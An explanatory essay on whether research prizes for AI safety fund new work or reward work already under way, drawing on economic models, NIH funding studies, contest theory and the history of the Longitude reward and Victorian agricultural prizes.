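# Do research prizes create new AI safety work or pay for work already under way?

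## What a prize pays for and what would have happened anyway

A research prize is a reward that a government, company, charity or private donor gives for a scientific or technical result. In 1714, for example, the British Parliament offered money for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Patents and research grants largely replaced prizes in the early twentieth century, but funders have returned to them since the 1990s. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022) cites data that the consultancy McKinsey gathered on 219 prizes worth at least $100,000 each. The share of the money that was for prizes with a goal named in advance rose from 3% before 1991 to 78% between 1991 and 2007.

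Funders now offer prizes for research in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They want research that would not otherwise exist. But a team that has nearly finished its research can also enter, and has a good chance of winning. If it wins, the funder has paid for work that would have been done anyway.

### Four ways to pay for research

An *inducement prize* is a reward that a funder announces in advance for reaching a stated goal. The Ansari X Prize, won in 2004, offered $10 million to the first private team to build a spacecraft able to carry three people and fly it to 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. A *recognition prize*, such as a Nobel, goes to finished work for which nobody set a goal beforehand. A *challenge grant* is paid up front to the winners of an open competition on a topic the funder has named. The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges,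 launched in 2003, work roughly like this, though some grantees can apply for more money once they have results. An *advance market commitment* (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a set quantity of a product that meets a specification. Several governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion AMC for pneumococcal vaccines in 2009.

Economists divide these instruments by what triggers the payment. Grants are "push" funding, which pays for effort in advance, whether or not it succeeds. Inducement prizes and AMCs are "pull" funding, which pays only after someone has produced a result. A grant-maker has to judge in advance who is likely to succeed, and loses the money if that judgement is wrong. With a prize, the entrants bear the cost of failing and, as Kudymowa and colleagues explain, the sponsor does not have to know who will reach the goal or how.

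A grant can pay a salary without which the work would stop, but prize money arrives after the work is done, so only the promise of it could have prompted that work. The promise reaches everyone who hears of the prize, including people who would have done the same thing without it. A recognition prize makes no promise tied to a particular goal, so it can mostly affect what people choose to work on next.

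### Five things a winning entry can be

Evaluators call the difference that funding makes its *additionality*: the part of a funded result that would not have existed, or not as soon, without the funding. A draft *Policy Evaluation Glossary* for government programmes treats it as a comparison between a programme's output and what would have occurred anyway. In the case of a prize:

*additionality = value of what happened with the prize − value of what would have happened without it*

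The last term is the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe it, so an evaluator has to estimate it. The consultancy Frontier Economics stresses this point in its *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024), written for the British funding body UKRI.

An invented example shows how much depends on that estimate. A funder offers $200,000 for the best test of deceptive behaviour in AI models, with entries due on 1 December. The winning team submits a test that puts a model in situations where lying would benefit it, and checks its answers against facts it has been shown to know. Suppose the test is worth 10 units a month to the developers who use it, and stays useful for 24 months after the deadline, when newer models will make it obsolete. With the prize, the field gets 240 units of value, though the units are arbitrary and only the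 differences matter. How much value the prize added depends on who the team were and what they had planned.

Perhaps its members work in online advertising, had never worked on AI safety, and built the test on evenings and weekends because they saw the announcement. In that case, the entry is *wholly new*. Without the prize they would have done none of this work, so all 240 units are additional.

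Perhaps they had the test half built and would have published it the following March, but the deadline made them hurry. This is *retiming*, the same work at another date, and the prize added three months of use, or 30 units. The *Policy Evaluation Glossary* gives the same rule under "acceleration", counting only the value of the change in timing and not the total benefits of the project. That value can still be large. If a developer releases a powerful model in January, a test that exists in December is worth far more than one that arrives in March, and a flat 10 units a month understates the gain. A prize can also delay work. If the team had finished in June and kept the test private until December so that rivals could not copy it, the field would have lost six months of use, or 60 units, because of the prize. Heidi Williams's *Innovation inducement prizes* (2012), a review written with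 US government agencies in mind, cites several authors who warn that researchers may become secretive in order to win.

A team of safety researchers might instead have dropped other work to enter. Without the prize, they would have finished a tool for reading a model's internal computations, which will now never appear. This is *displacement*, in which new work on the prize topic takes the place of other work by the same people. The test is entirely new, so a funder who looks only at the test sees 240 units. But the prize added 40 units if the abandoned tool would have been worth 200, and it caused a net loss of 60 if the tool would have been worth 300.

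The prize may instead have led to *improvement* of existing work. In this case, the test would have come out on the same day without the prize, but only for one company's models. The team extended it to four companies' models because the prize rules called for wider coverage. If the narrow version would have been worth 8 units a month and the wider one is worth 10, the prize added 2 units a month, or 48 units over 24 months.

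Last, the team may have finished the test on schedule for a conference paper, then rewritten the introduction to match the wording of the announcement and entered the competition. This is *relabelling*, and it adds nothing. The winners may later do excellent work with the $200,000, but that would be an effect of the money, which the funder could have given them as a grant.

Real entries mix these cases. A team can bring a test forward by a month, add a feature for the judges and neglect another project in the meantime, so the prize's net effect is the gains minus the losses. The cases are hard to tell apart because the judges receive the same test in each one and score its quality, which is always 10 units a month. The team knows, or has a fair idea, what it would have done without the prize, but it also has a reason to describe its work as new.

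### The entry, the researcher and the field

The answer also depends on how widely one measures the prize's effect. For a single entry, the question is whether this test would have existed without the prize, and when. For a researcher's whole output, it is whether the people who built the test produced more or better work in total than they would have otherwise. For the field, the question covers everyone, including winners, losers, people who read the announcement and never entered, and people who changed their plans because of who won.

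A prize can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Displacement is the clearest case, since the entry is new but its authors' total output may not have increased. Conversely, suppose the winning test was relabelled existing work, but thirty other teams also entered and lost, and five of them came from outside AI safety and stayed. The funder's $200,000 went to work that already existed, but the field still grew. The advertising engineers' test was new by any measure of their own output, but if a university group was about to publish nearly the same test, the field gained little beyond a second copy. The duplication may still have some value. Williams notes that several teams with different ideas may be worth having when nobody knows which approach will work.

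Recognition prizes can have very different effects on the winning work and on research more widely. The winning work is finished before the award, so in most cases the award cannot have added to it. But Kudymowa and colleagues put a lot of weight on a study by Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), who compared scientific topics that had won prizes with similar topics that had not, and found about 40% more publications on the prizewinning topics in the five to ten years after the award. This is a large effect on a topic, but not necessarily on the field, because a topic can grow by drawing people away from neighbouring topics, which would be displacement on a larger scale.

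There is some evidence that prizes pull attention in this way. Kudymowa and colleagues also describe work by Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018), who found that researchers working close to a prizewinner's subject received fewer citations after the award. The winner's extra attention offset these researchers' loss only in fields that other scientists had rarely cited. Citations measure attention rather than the amount of research done, so the finding does not settle whether neighbouring topics shrink.

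A safety funder ultimately cares about the effect on the field as a whole, and what counts as a gain depends on how the funder defines the field. If the field is tests for deception, anyone who switches to the topic counts as a gain. If it is all of AI safety, someone who leaves advertising still counts as a gain, but someone who leaves other safety work counts only to the extent that the new work is better than the old.

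### How little anyone has measured

Williams notes that sponsors had awarded all but a handful of the roughly 200 prizes on McKinsey's list, but a winner is no evidence of what would have happened without the prize. Her example is the Archon X Prize for Genomics, which offered $10 million for a method of sequencing 100 human genomes in 10 days at less than $10,000 each. A number of firms were already investing in better sequencing before the sponsors announced the prize. This is probably common, because sponsors choose the goal that looks most useful, and other investors with the same information have often chosen it already.

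Williams would ask of any prize whether the technology would have appeared without it, and whether the prize made it arrive sooner or turn out better. If the prize made no difference on any of these, it paid for work that would have happened anyway. She found very few studies that tried to answer these questions. Two used historical records, one on the prizes of the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939 and the other on prizes in Meiji-era Japan. Both found that prizes were associated with more patents.

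*The impact of innovation inducement prizes* (Gök, 2013), a review for the British innovation charity Nesta, called the evidence "scarce". Few studies had counted innovations, and those that did rarely tested whether the same innovations would have appeared anyway. McKinsey had found that sponsors never evaluated the impact of more than 40% of prizes. Gök thought the evidence was scarce partly because governments had only recently rediscovered prizes. Gök also thought it was harder to assess whether innovations would have appeared anyway for prizes than for other kinds of support, and noted that entrants seem to care more about other rewards than about money.

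Kudymowa and colleagues reviewed the evidence again in 2022, in a report commissioned by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety research. The study of English agricultural prizes was the only article they found that tried to establish a causal effect of inducement prizes on the amount of innovation. (They class the Japanese awards as recognition prizes.) They trust the direction of the study's result but doubt that much of it applies to modern technology. They still have medium confidence that prizes can spur innovation, based mostly on four quasi-experimental studies, several of which measured outcomes such as collaboration or publications instead of inventions.

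The newest of these reviews, Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (July 2026), is a digest of ten papers with shorter notes on others. Challenge Works has run more than 100 prizes over the past decade, so it has an obvious interest in prizes working. It calls them "a proven tool to spur innovation" in the introduction, but concedes a few pages later that only a limited number of studies contain convincing counterfactual analysis. The concession deserves more weight than the slogan because it goes against the organisation's interests. Only one of the ten papers tests statistically whether prizes raised the total amount of innovation, and it is again the study of English agricultural prizes. Four reviews over fourteen years agree that prizes can work, but they rely on this same study for evidence that prizes increase total innovation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

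In a randomised experiment that Williams describes, Boudreau and Lakhani (2011) had more than 500 programmers work for ten days on a problem from NASA. Some groups competed for $1,000 and others for a prize without cash, and the cash nearly doubled their performance. That is good evidence that cash increases effort among people who are already in a contest. The experiment doesn't show what those programmers would have done with the ten days without the contest, which a funder needs to know to judge whether a prize creates additional work.

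Funders who prefer grants do not have much better evidence to rely on. Frontier Economics started from more than 140 studies of how to evaluate research and innovation programmes, read 30 of them closely, and searched specifically for randomised trials. It found only one in which the funder had built randomisation into the programme. It also notes that in small, emerging areas a programme may support every eligible researcher, leaving nobody to compare them with. A well-advertised prize in a narrow area of AI safety could easily have the same problem, since nearly everyone able to enter would have heard of it.

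## Why people already doing the work are the likeliest to enter

A researcher who hears about a prize can ignore it, submit existing work, or start something new. A simple model of this choice needs five quantities: the cash prize (*V*), the reputational value of winning (*R*), the chance of winning (*p*), the resources, mostly time, needed to rewrite existing work to fit the prize (*c_old*), and the resources needed to do new work (*c_new*).

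An estimate of what a researcher gives up to do new work should include the value of whatever they would otherwise have done with those months, minus any benefit the work brings apart from the prize, such as a publication. If the result is zero or less, the researcher had good reason to do the work anyway, so it should be counted as existing work.

*gain from entering existing work = p_old × (V + R) − c_old*

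*gain from entering new work = p_new × (V + R) − c_new*

The researcher picks the option with the larger gain, and stays out if both gains are negative. Existing work and a new project have different chances of winning because the existing work has already succeeded, while the new project may produce nothing by the deadline.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder offers $100,000 for a test of deceptive behaviour in AI models, and winning is worth another $50,000 in reputation. One team has already finished a test. A second team works on AI safety but would have to build a test from scratch, with an even chance of finishing in time. A third would also have to learn the field.

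| Team | Chance of winning | Cost of entering | Expected gain | Cash prize at which entering breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a finished test | 20% | $2,000 | $28,000 | none needed |
| Safety researchers starting from scratch | 10% | $40,000 | −$25,000 | $350,000 |
| Newcomers to the field | 5% | $60,000 | −$52,500 | $1,150,000 |

Only the first team enters. It would enter even without a cash prize, since a 20% chance of a reputational gain worth $50,000 is worth $10,000, and the rewriting costs $2,000. The funder gets one entry, which is relabelled work, even though nobody cheated and the judges made no mistake. People who have nearly finished their work have both low costs and good odds, so they are the first to find a prize worth entering.

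### What a larger prize changes

If the funder raises the prize to $400,000, the first team submits the same test and expects $60,000 more for it. The safety researchers now enter too, with an expected gain of only $5,000, while the newcomers still stay out. The larger prize has therefore produced a new entry. But a bigger prize also attracts more rivals. If they cut everyone's chance of winning by a fifth, the safety researchers would drop out again, because they would be doing $40,000 of work for an expected $36,000. The team with the finished test would still expect to come out $70,000 ahead.

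A large prize might also persuade the first team to build something new. That happens only if

*(p_new − p_old) × (V + R) > c_new − c_old*

For this team, a new project would cost twenty times as much as rewriting the old one and have half the chance of winning. No prize would be large enough to make the new project the better choice, because its expected winnings would always be half those of the rewrite.

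Prize money can still motivate this team to improve its existing work. Suppose $10,000 of extra testing would raise its chance of winning from 20% to 30%. The testing pays for itself once *V + R* passes $100,000, which requires a cash prize above $50,000. This fits the result of the NASA programming contest described earlier. A larger prize can therefore improve entries from people who would have entered anyway, even where it attracts few new entrants.

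The model leaves out another advantage of existing work, which is that someone has already paid for it. A team starting from scratch has to find $40,000 now for a prize it may win in a year. Hanson's *Prizes versus Grants* quotes a *New York Times* account that grants took over from prizes because, as science advanced, researchers often had to buy expensive equipment and hire staff before they had any chance of a discovery. A newcomer without savings or an employer's backing may therefore stay out even when the expected gain is positive.

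### The cost of each new entry

A funder can turn all this into two numbers:

*additional share = entries that exist only because of the prize ÷ all entries*

*cost per additional entry = (prize money + running costs) ÷ entries that exist only because of the prize*

Suppose a prize fund of $500,000, with another $100,000 in running costs, draws 40 entries. Without the prize, 28 of them would have existed on the same date, 6 would have come later and 6 would not have existed. The funder has spent $15,000 per entry, but only 15% of the entries are new, so each new entry cost $100,000.

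That calculation leaves out the benefit of the six entries that came sooner. In the earlier example, a test that arrived three months early gained an eighth of its 24-month useful life. If these six gained as much, together they are worth three quarters of a new entry, and the cost per new entry falls to about $89,000. Displacement raises the cost by more than this. If the six new entries came from safety researchers who each gave up a tool worth 200 units to build a test worth 240, their combined net gain equals the value of one test. The cost per new entry, after subtracting what the researchers gave up, is then about $343,000, even with the early arrivals counted.

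Now suppose that every winner is among the 28. The funder has paid $500,000 to people whose work would have appeared on the same day anyway, and nothing to the six teams that did new work because of the prize. The cost per new entry is still $100,000, because the chance of winning drew those teams in even though they lost. If their entries lost narrowly, the field has six more useful tests, but if they were poor, the funder has spent $600,000 to get six other tests a little sooner.

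The effect on the next round may be worse. The six losing teams have each spent $40,000 of their own time and money, or $240,000 in total. Other teams considering starting from scratch will notice who won and lower their estimate of *p*. The news hardly matters to a team with a finished test, since entering costs it so little.

One round is weak evidence, though. If all 40 entries were of the same quality, the 28 would win all five equal prizes by chance about 15% of the time. With ten prizes, they would win them all only 1.5% of the time, so that result would give the funder much better reason to think that existing work has an advantage.

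### The price of moving a scientist

How many people start new work for a prize depends mostly on *c_new*. A large part of that is the *switching cost*, which is what a researcher gives up in time, skill and output by moving to a different topic. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) gives the most direct estimate, using the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research. Scientists can propose almost anything in the NIH's open competitions, but the agency also issues "requests for applications", which set money aside for research on a named topic. These requests are challenge grants rather than prizes.

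Myers paired roughly 140,000 scientists with the calls they could have answered, which gave 20.2 million pairs. The scientist applied in about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs. Myers asked what distinguished those pairs from the rest.

To measure how close a call was to a scientist's past work, Myers used an algorithm that Lin and Wilbur (2007) developed for finding related biomedical articles. It estimates how likely someone interested in one document is to be interested in another. Each topic in a document gets a weight, which rises with how heavily the document uses the topic and falls with how common the topic is elsewhere. The similarity of documents *a* and *b* is then

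*similarity(a, b) = sum over all topics of (weight in a × weight in b)*

Myers compared the stated objectives of each call with each scientist's earlier publications. Two texts score highly when both focus heavily on topics that are rare in other documents.

The effect of money was harder to measure, because scientists expect a well-funded call to attract competitors, and that can discourage them from applying even if they want the money. Myers first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the size of the fund, the similarity score and other features of the call. He then added up the predictions for everyone else to get the number of rivals each scientist should expect, and estimated the effects of money and similarity again with that number held fixed.

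In one version of the estimate, in the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, a fund one standard deviation larger raised applications by 2.4 per 10,000 pairs before the correction and by 4.1 after it. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread between cases.) But one standard deviation more similarity raised applications by 17.5 per 10,000, about three times the average rate. Across the four versions that measure both effects in standard deviations and allow for rivals, the effect of similarity was three to six times that of money.

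The pull is strongest for scientists whose work is already closest to the topic. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Even a scientist at the 80th percentile is closer to the topic than four fifths of potential applicants. In the model, only the few scientists already working on something very similar have a low enough cost to apply.

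Myers also worked out that a scientist needs about four times as much expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of getting it) to accept a project one standard deviation further from past work. That distance is small. In one of the appendix's examples, a researcher has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be a close next project. A DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, is about one standard deviation further away. In his lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) gives the elasticity as about 0.1, so a 10% rise in expected funding shifts similarity by about 1%.

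The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of the same move at an extra $1 million a year. The published paper's abstract gives no dollar amount.

If scientists could change topic freely, they would keep applying to any well-funded call until it was no more attractive than the open competitions. Myers found that targeted calls stayed more attractive. Their first-year awards were about 9% larger than open awards in the same research area and year, and about 22% larger than open awards to the same scientist. Myers concludes that targeted calls give applicants what economists call a rent, a payment beyond what they could get elsewhere. For scientists whose current work is far from the topic, the cost of switching uses up the rent. Scientists already on the topic keep most of it, as the team with the finished test does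 in the model.

The calls were not a random sample of topics, which could bias the estimated price. NIH staff told Myers that they often use calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may avoid those topics because they find them unpromising, and the estimate would then include their dislike of the topic as well as the cost of moving. Pressure from Congress may bias the estimate in the opposite direction, since it tends to favour diseases where the scientific opportunities are good. Myers tested whether the calls were following fashionable topics and found no evidence that they were.

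However, the scientists who pursued these targeted grants were more productive, and Myers thinks this may more than make up for the extra cost. Winners also changed the direction of their research and kept to the new one, though the later section on challenge grants discusses whether calls in general change what people study.

Biomedical researchers also seem to change direction quite readily when they choose the new direction themselves. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction*, based on interviews with 21 of them, found that changes between winning a grant and publishing the results were common, and that some followed a chance discovery. This fits with Myers's high price if following up one's own surprising result takes much less money than adopting a funder's topic. A prize requires researchers to adopt the funder's topic at their own expense.

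### How well people do after they move

Moving to a new topic may also lower *p*. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared the outcomes of work that stayed close to its authors' earlier research with the outcomes of work that did not. It covered 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2020 and 1.72 million US patents from 1980 to 2015.

For each paper, the team listed the journals it cited and compared them with the journals the same researcher had cited in the previous three years. An identical mix scored 0 and a mix with nothing in common scored 1. For patents, they used technology classes instead of journals. They then counted "hits", which were papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year.

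Papers that stayed closest to the author's previous work were hits 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for papers that moved furthest from it. The same decline appeared across nearly all fields of science and in patenting, at different career stages and with different kinds of funding, and it has grown steeper over five decades.

People who change subject may differ from those who stay, perhaps because their earlier work was going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore studied moves prompted by outside events. Some researchers changed topics after journals retracted papers they had been building on. Others moved to COVID-19 research because of the pandemic. Papers on COVID-19 drew many more citations than usual, but among these, too, researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work did worse.

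Newcomers are therefore likely to face poor odds of winning a prize, even after making the effort to move. If judges' choices followed the same pattern as citations, those who moved furthest would have less than a third of the chance of those who stayed closest. That assumption may well be wrong, because judges can reward a fresh approach that other researchers are slow to cite. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, the evaluator thought the paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, and suggested that slow rewards or changing tastes among journals might explain some of the penalty.

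*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) shows a penalty for changing discipline even among people applying for PhDs. They have had little time to build the reputations and contacts whose loss might explain much of the difficulty for established scientists. Applicants who tried to change discipline had a harder time getting in, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce work of exceptional impact. The study also has suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removed about three quarters of the admissions penalty. A safety prize might avoid this sort of penalty by judging entries anonymously, but that would not fill gaps in entrants' training.

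### Does machine learning have lower switching costs?

Neither Myers nor Hill and colleagues estimated what it would cost to get a machine learning researcher to change topics, so applying their results to AI safety prizes takes some guesswork. Equipment is the clearest difference between biomedical and machine learning research. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, and much of it is useful only for certain kinds of experiment. Machine learning researchers can rent computing power by the hour, use the same chips for almost any topic, and often download the models and code they need.

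A prize entry is also a shorter commitment. An NIH grant usually redirects several years of a laboratory's work, and the fourfold price applies to a move of that kind. A prize entry might take three months, after which the researcher can go back to the old topic. This should make researchers more willing to enter, although it also makes them less likely to stay with the new topic.

Lost pay, however, raises the cost of entering. An engineer who earns $400,000 a year gives up $100,000 by taking three unpaid months to work on an entry. Students and people who work on weekends give up less, so a prize is more likely to attract them than experienced engineers. Some safety research also requires access to the internals of the most advanced models, which outsiders mostly can't get at any price. Barriers unrelated to equipment, such as having to learn which questions are open and which approaches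 have already failed, probably exist in every field, and the breadth of the pivot penalty supports this.

Switching topics is probably easier in machine learning than in biomedicine on average, but the difficulty should vary a lot with the topic. An engineer who already tests language models for a living would have little to learn before entering a prize for a better test of deception, so that prize has a fair chance of attracting newcomers. The same engineer would have far more to learn before entering a prize for a mathematical theory of how an AI system should treat its own shutdown, and most of the people able to submit a good entry are probably working on that subject already. AI systems that write code and papers are making new work easier, though they also make it easier to repackage existing work.

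### Rivals, duplicated effort and grants

If a prize does persuade people to start new work, it can persuade too many of them. The economist Brian Wright showed why in *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983), which compared patents, prizes and research contracts in a single model. Like boats overfishing a shared lake, each team that enters considers its own chance of winning but ignores that part of this chance comes at the expense of other teams, who might have solved the problem without it.

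Suppose a solution is worth $1 million and the funder offers that full amount as the prize. Each team that enters spends $100,000 and has an independent 30% chance of finding a solution. If several succeed, each is equally likely to win the prize. A fourth team is worth having because it adds about $103,000 in expected value, but a fifth would add only about $72,000. Teams will keep entering as long as their expected winnings exceed $100,000, however, so nine will enter. The five extra teams together spend $500,000 to raise the chance of a solution from 76% to 96%, which is worth about $200,000.

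The funder can correct this by offering less than the solution is worth. In this example, a prize of $550,000 would attract exactly four teams. But to find that figure, the funder has to know roughly what the work costs and how likely it is to succeed.

In many later models, the buyer does better by restricting entry. In *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995), Curtis Taylor showed that when anyone can enter a research tournament, each entrant may do too little work, because the chance of winning is too small to justify more. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) found that for a broad class of tournaments the best number of entrants is two. These models mostly concern a buyer who wants one good result at the lowest cost, but a funder that wants to attract people to a field has reason to tolerate more entrants.

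Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) analysed 9,661 software contests and found that additional rivals reduced the average competitor's effort but raised the chance that somebody would produce an outstanding solution. For the most uncertain problems, the second effect was larger. Much of AI safety is similarly uncertain, so having several teams work on the same question may be less wasteful than Wright's argument implies.

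In Wright's comparison, whether a prize or a contract (which is close to a grant) works better depends on what the funder and the researchers know. If the funder knows as much as the researchers, it can pay the right number of teams directly, and no prize can improve on that. A prize does better when researchers know more than the funder about their own costs and chances of success, as long as the funder knows what a solution is worth.

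Grants can produce about as much new work as a prize. The earlier prize had a $500,000 fund and produced six new entries. The same money would pay for twelve new projects at $40,000 each, and if half of them failed, the funder would also get six results. If a third of the grantees would have done the work anyway, only four of those results would be new. Grants would also help teams that cannot afford to work unpaid, though the prize would reach teams that the funder has never heard of.

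Wright's argument concerns teams that have not yet done the research. When one team has already finished, the others expect to lose, so the danger that none of them will enter is greater than the danger that too many will. In *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (2003), Che and Gale considered contestants of unequal ability and found that the buyer should handicap the most efficient one. A handicap gives both the weaker contestant and the stronger one more reason to work hard. In a safety prize, the team with the finished test has a similar lead, and it would do less to keep that lead if it knew that nobody else would enter.

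## The Longitude reward and the agricultural prizes of Victorian England

Writers on prizes often use the Longitude reward to show that a large sum can draw a solution from someone no grant-maker would have picked. In the popular account, that person is John Harrison, a carpenter who taught himself to build clocks. Historians have since worked through the surviving papers, so we can now ask which contributions the reward produced.

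### The terms of 1714

Sailors in 1714 could work out how far north or south they were, but not how far east or west. The Longitude Act, which Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Inventors* transcribes in part, promised £10,000 to the first person to find a method accurate to one degree of a great circle, or 60 geographical miles. The reward was £15,000 for accuracy within 40 miles and £20,000 for accuracy within 30 miles, or half a degree.

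The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator can find the longitude by comparing local time with the time at home. To earn the £20,000, a clock had to be within two minutes, or half a degree, of the correct time at the end of the voyage. On a six-week crossing, that allows an error of about three seconds a day.

The Act also let its judges, the Commissioners of Longitude, make research grants of up to £2,000, according to History of Information's *The British Government Provides Financial Incentive for Finding the Longitude at Sea*. Schaffer (2014), in *Chronometers, charts, charisma*, cites work by the historian Rebekah Higgitt showing that people in the eighteenth century hardly ever spoke of a "Longitude Prize". The Act offered rewards, often to repay claimants' costs, and these eventually made up about a third of the Commissioners' spending. Because the Longitude case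 mixed prizes with grants, it is hard to credit the results to the prize alone.

People had also been working on the problem for decades. Robert Hooke investigated sea clocks in the seventeenth century and concluded that making one accurate enough was virtually impossible, according to MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem*. *Sailing the Oceans and Seeking Longitude before 1714* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) stresses how far the Act continued earlier efforts. Isaac Newton advised on the Act and, Schaffer notes, set out which approaches were viable. Somebody would probably have kept working on the problem without the reward, though perhaps different people, and perhaps later.

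### Harrison's clocks

Harrison was 21 when the Act passed in 1714, and he built his first sea clock, now known as H1, between 1730 and 1735. H1 was not already under way when the reward was announced, and it may well have been wholly new work. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, collected data on the inventors of marine chronometers, as accurate sea clocks came to be called, and argue that the prize brought key inventors into the field.

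But an ambitious clockmaker could also have taken up the problem for the challenge, or in the hope of selling clocks to shipowners. The Commissioners' minutes don't show why Harrison started, because they begin in 1737, when H1 was already two years old. Public interest in H1 seems to have led the Commissioners to meet. The historian Alexi Baker, in a commentary for Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*, adds that nobody has definitively confirmed an earlier meeting, and that the minutes contain copying errors and leave out some later meetings.

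At that first meeting, the Commissioners agreed to pay Harrison £500, half of it in advance, to build a better clock within two years. He finished H2 on time but found a fundamental flaw in it, so it never had a sea trial. He then spent nineteen years on H3. A Navy Office account held by Royal Museums Greenwich lists several payments to him between June 1737 and September 1764 for developing and testing his timekeepers.

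Few clockmakers could have afforded to spend 22 years on two clocks they never sold. H2 and H3 probably would not have existed without these payments, but they are evidence for grants rather than prizes. The payments seem to have mattered less to other inventors. An earlier version of Burton and Nicholas's study, *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude* (2015), found that the timing of the payments did not systematically influence when inventors entered the field or took out patents.

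Harrison tested his clock H1 on a voyage to Lisbon, then declined to compete for the reward and continued his research for 24 years. According to History Today's *Longitude*, newly found documents suggest that the clock reached Lisbon with a far larger error than the rules allowed. If so, his slowness wasn't harmful retiming, because he had no finished work to hold back.

H4, the timekeeper that finally succeeded, was a large watch that began as a side project. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Explorers*, Harrison had been improving watches while he worked on the much larger clock. In 1753 the watchmaker John Jefferys built a pocket watch to Harrison's design, and it kept time so well that Harrison began H4 two years later. He finished it in 1759.

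The pocket watch might have existed without any reward, but without one it is harder to explain why Harrison would have turned it into a very expensive instrument for use at sea. H4 is therefore probably best described as an enormous improvement of existing work, which he may have been able to make only because of what he learned during two decades of paid work on the clocks. Historians cannot separate the effect of the £20,000 promise from that of the grants, because Harrison had both throughout.

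H4 lost five seconds on its voyage to Jamaica, after correction for its known daily error. This amounted to 1.25 minutes of longitude (sixtieths of a degree), according to the Captain Cook Society's *Solving the problem of longitude*. The limit was 30 minutes. The Commissioners thought the result might have been a fluke, paid Harrison £2,500 and asked for more trials. In 1765 they proposed to pay him a further £7,500 once he had explained how the watch worked and handed over his timekeepers, and another £10,000 once other timekeepers had been made and had passed a trial, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison*.

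Harrison resented these terms and petitioned Parliament and the king for the rest of his money. But the navy had little use for a watch that only one person knew how to make. The explanation and the copies may be the clearest examples of what the reward added, since Harrison had already built H4 when the Commissioners set these conditions.

### Mayer's tables

The main alternative to using a clock to find longitude was using the Moon. Ruane (2010), in a review of *Between Theory and Observations*, compares the Moon to an hour hand moving across a clock face made of stars. A navigator who measures the Moon's angular distance from a star can look up the time at home in a set of tables. The Moon moves by roughly its own width every hour, so if the tables are wrong by half a minute of arc, the longitude will be wrong by about a quarter of a degree. The German astronomer Tobias Mayer's tables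 were about that accurate, according to Forbes's *Tobias Mayer's Claim for the Longitude Prize* (1975).

As far as anyone can tell, Mayer did not begin with the reward in mind. He observed the Moon in 1747 and 1748 while making maps in Nuremberg, according to a short biography by Richard Baum. Mapmakers also need accurate longitudes, so he had a professional reason to study the Moon. He later adapted formulae from an essay on Jupiter and Saturn by the mathematician Leonhard Euler, which had won a prize from the Paris Academy of Sciences. So even without the Longitude reward, other prizes would have encouraged this kind of mathematics.

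Mayer published his first lunar tables in 1753. The set he submitted to the Admiralty in 1754 was a revision of these (Smith 2010, *Mayer earned the lunar-table prize*). The Victorian historian of science William Whewell thought the success of the first set had encouraged Mayer to improve it.

Mayer's 1753 tables come closest to relabelling in the Longitude case, since he had already published them for other reasons. His revision of them may count as an improvement made for the reward, but only if Whewell was wrong about Mayer's motive or gave only part of it. Historians would need to know when Mayer first thought of claiming the reward and how much of the revision he had done by then.

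Parliament awarded £3,000 to Mayer's heirs in 1765, after he had died. Euler received £300 and, according to the historians whom Smith cites, was surprised to get it. If so, the award cannot have been his reason for doing the work. Smith and Ruane disagree about how much of Mayer's theory came from Euler, but this doesn't affect what the reward added, because Mayer and Euler had both done the work before the awards.

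Mayer's claim to the reward had a larger effect on how sailors used his tables. Forbes traces the *Nautical Almanac*, which the Astronomer Royal Nevil Maskelyne published every year from 1766, directly to the negotiations over that claim. The almanac gave navigators the Moon's position in a form they could use at sea. A prize can therefore help put the winning work into use even if it did little to create it.

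### A century of prizes for farm machinery

Nobody can observe what would have happened in the eighteenth century without the Longitude Act. The Royal Agricultural Society of England provides better evidence because it offered prizes for farm machinery almost every year for a century, and the topics changed from year to year. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, used its records to compare the same kinds of machinery in years with and without prizes. The reviews described earlier rely on this study for evidence that prizes increase total innovation.

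Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements in the Society's competitions, and the judges made 1,986 awards. The Society announced most prizes a year before each annual show. In 1856, for example, it offered £500 for a steam cultivator that could economically replace the plough or the spade. The judges tested reaping machines on working farms and used a specially invented instrument to measure the force needed to pull a plough.

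They could also reward machines for which the Society had announced no prize. It announced 205 silver medals but awarded 498, so at least 293 were recognition prizes. Brunt and colleagues based their estimates on the announced prizes, since only these could have prompted inventors to work on a particular machine.

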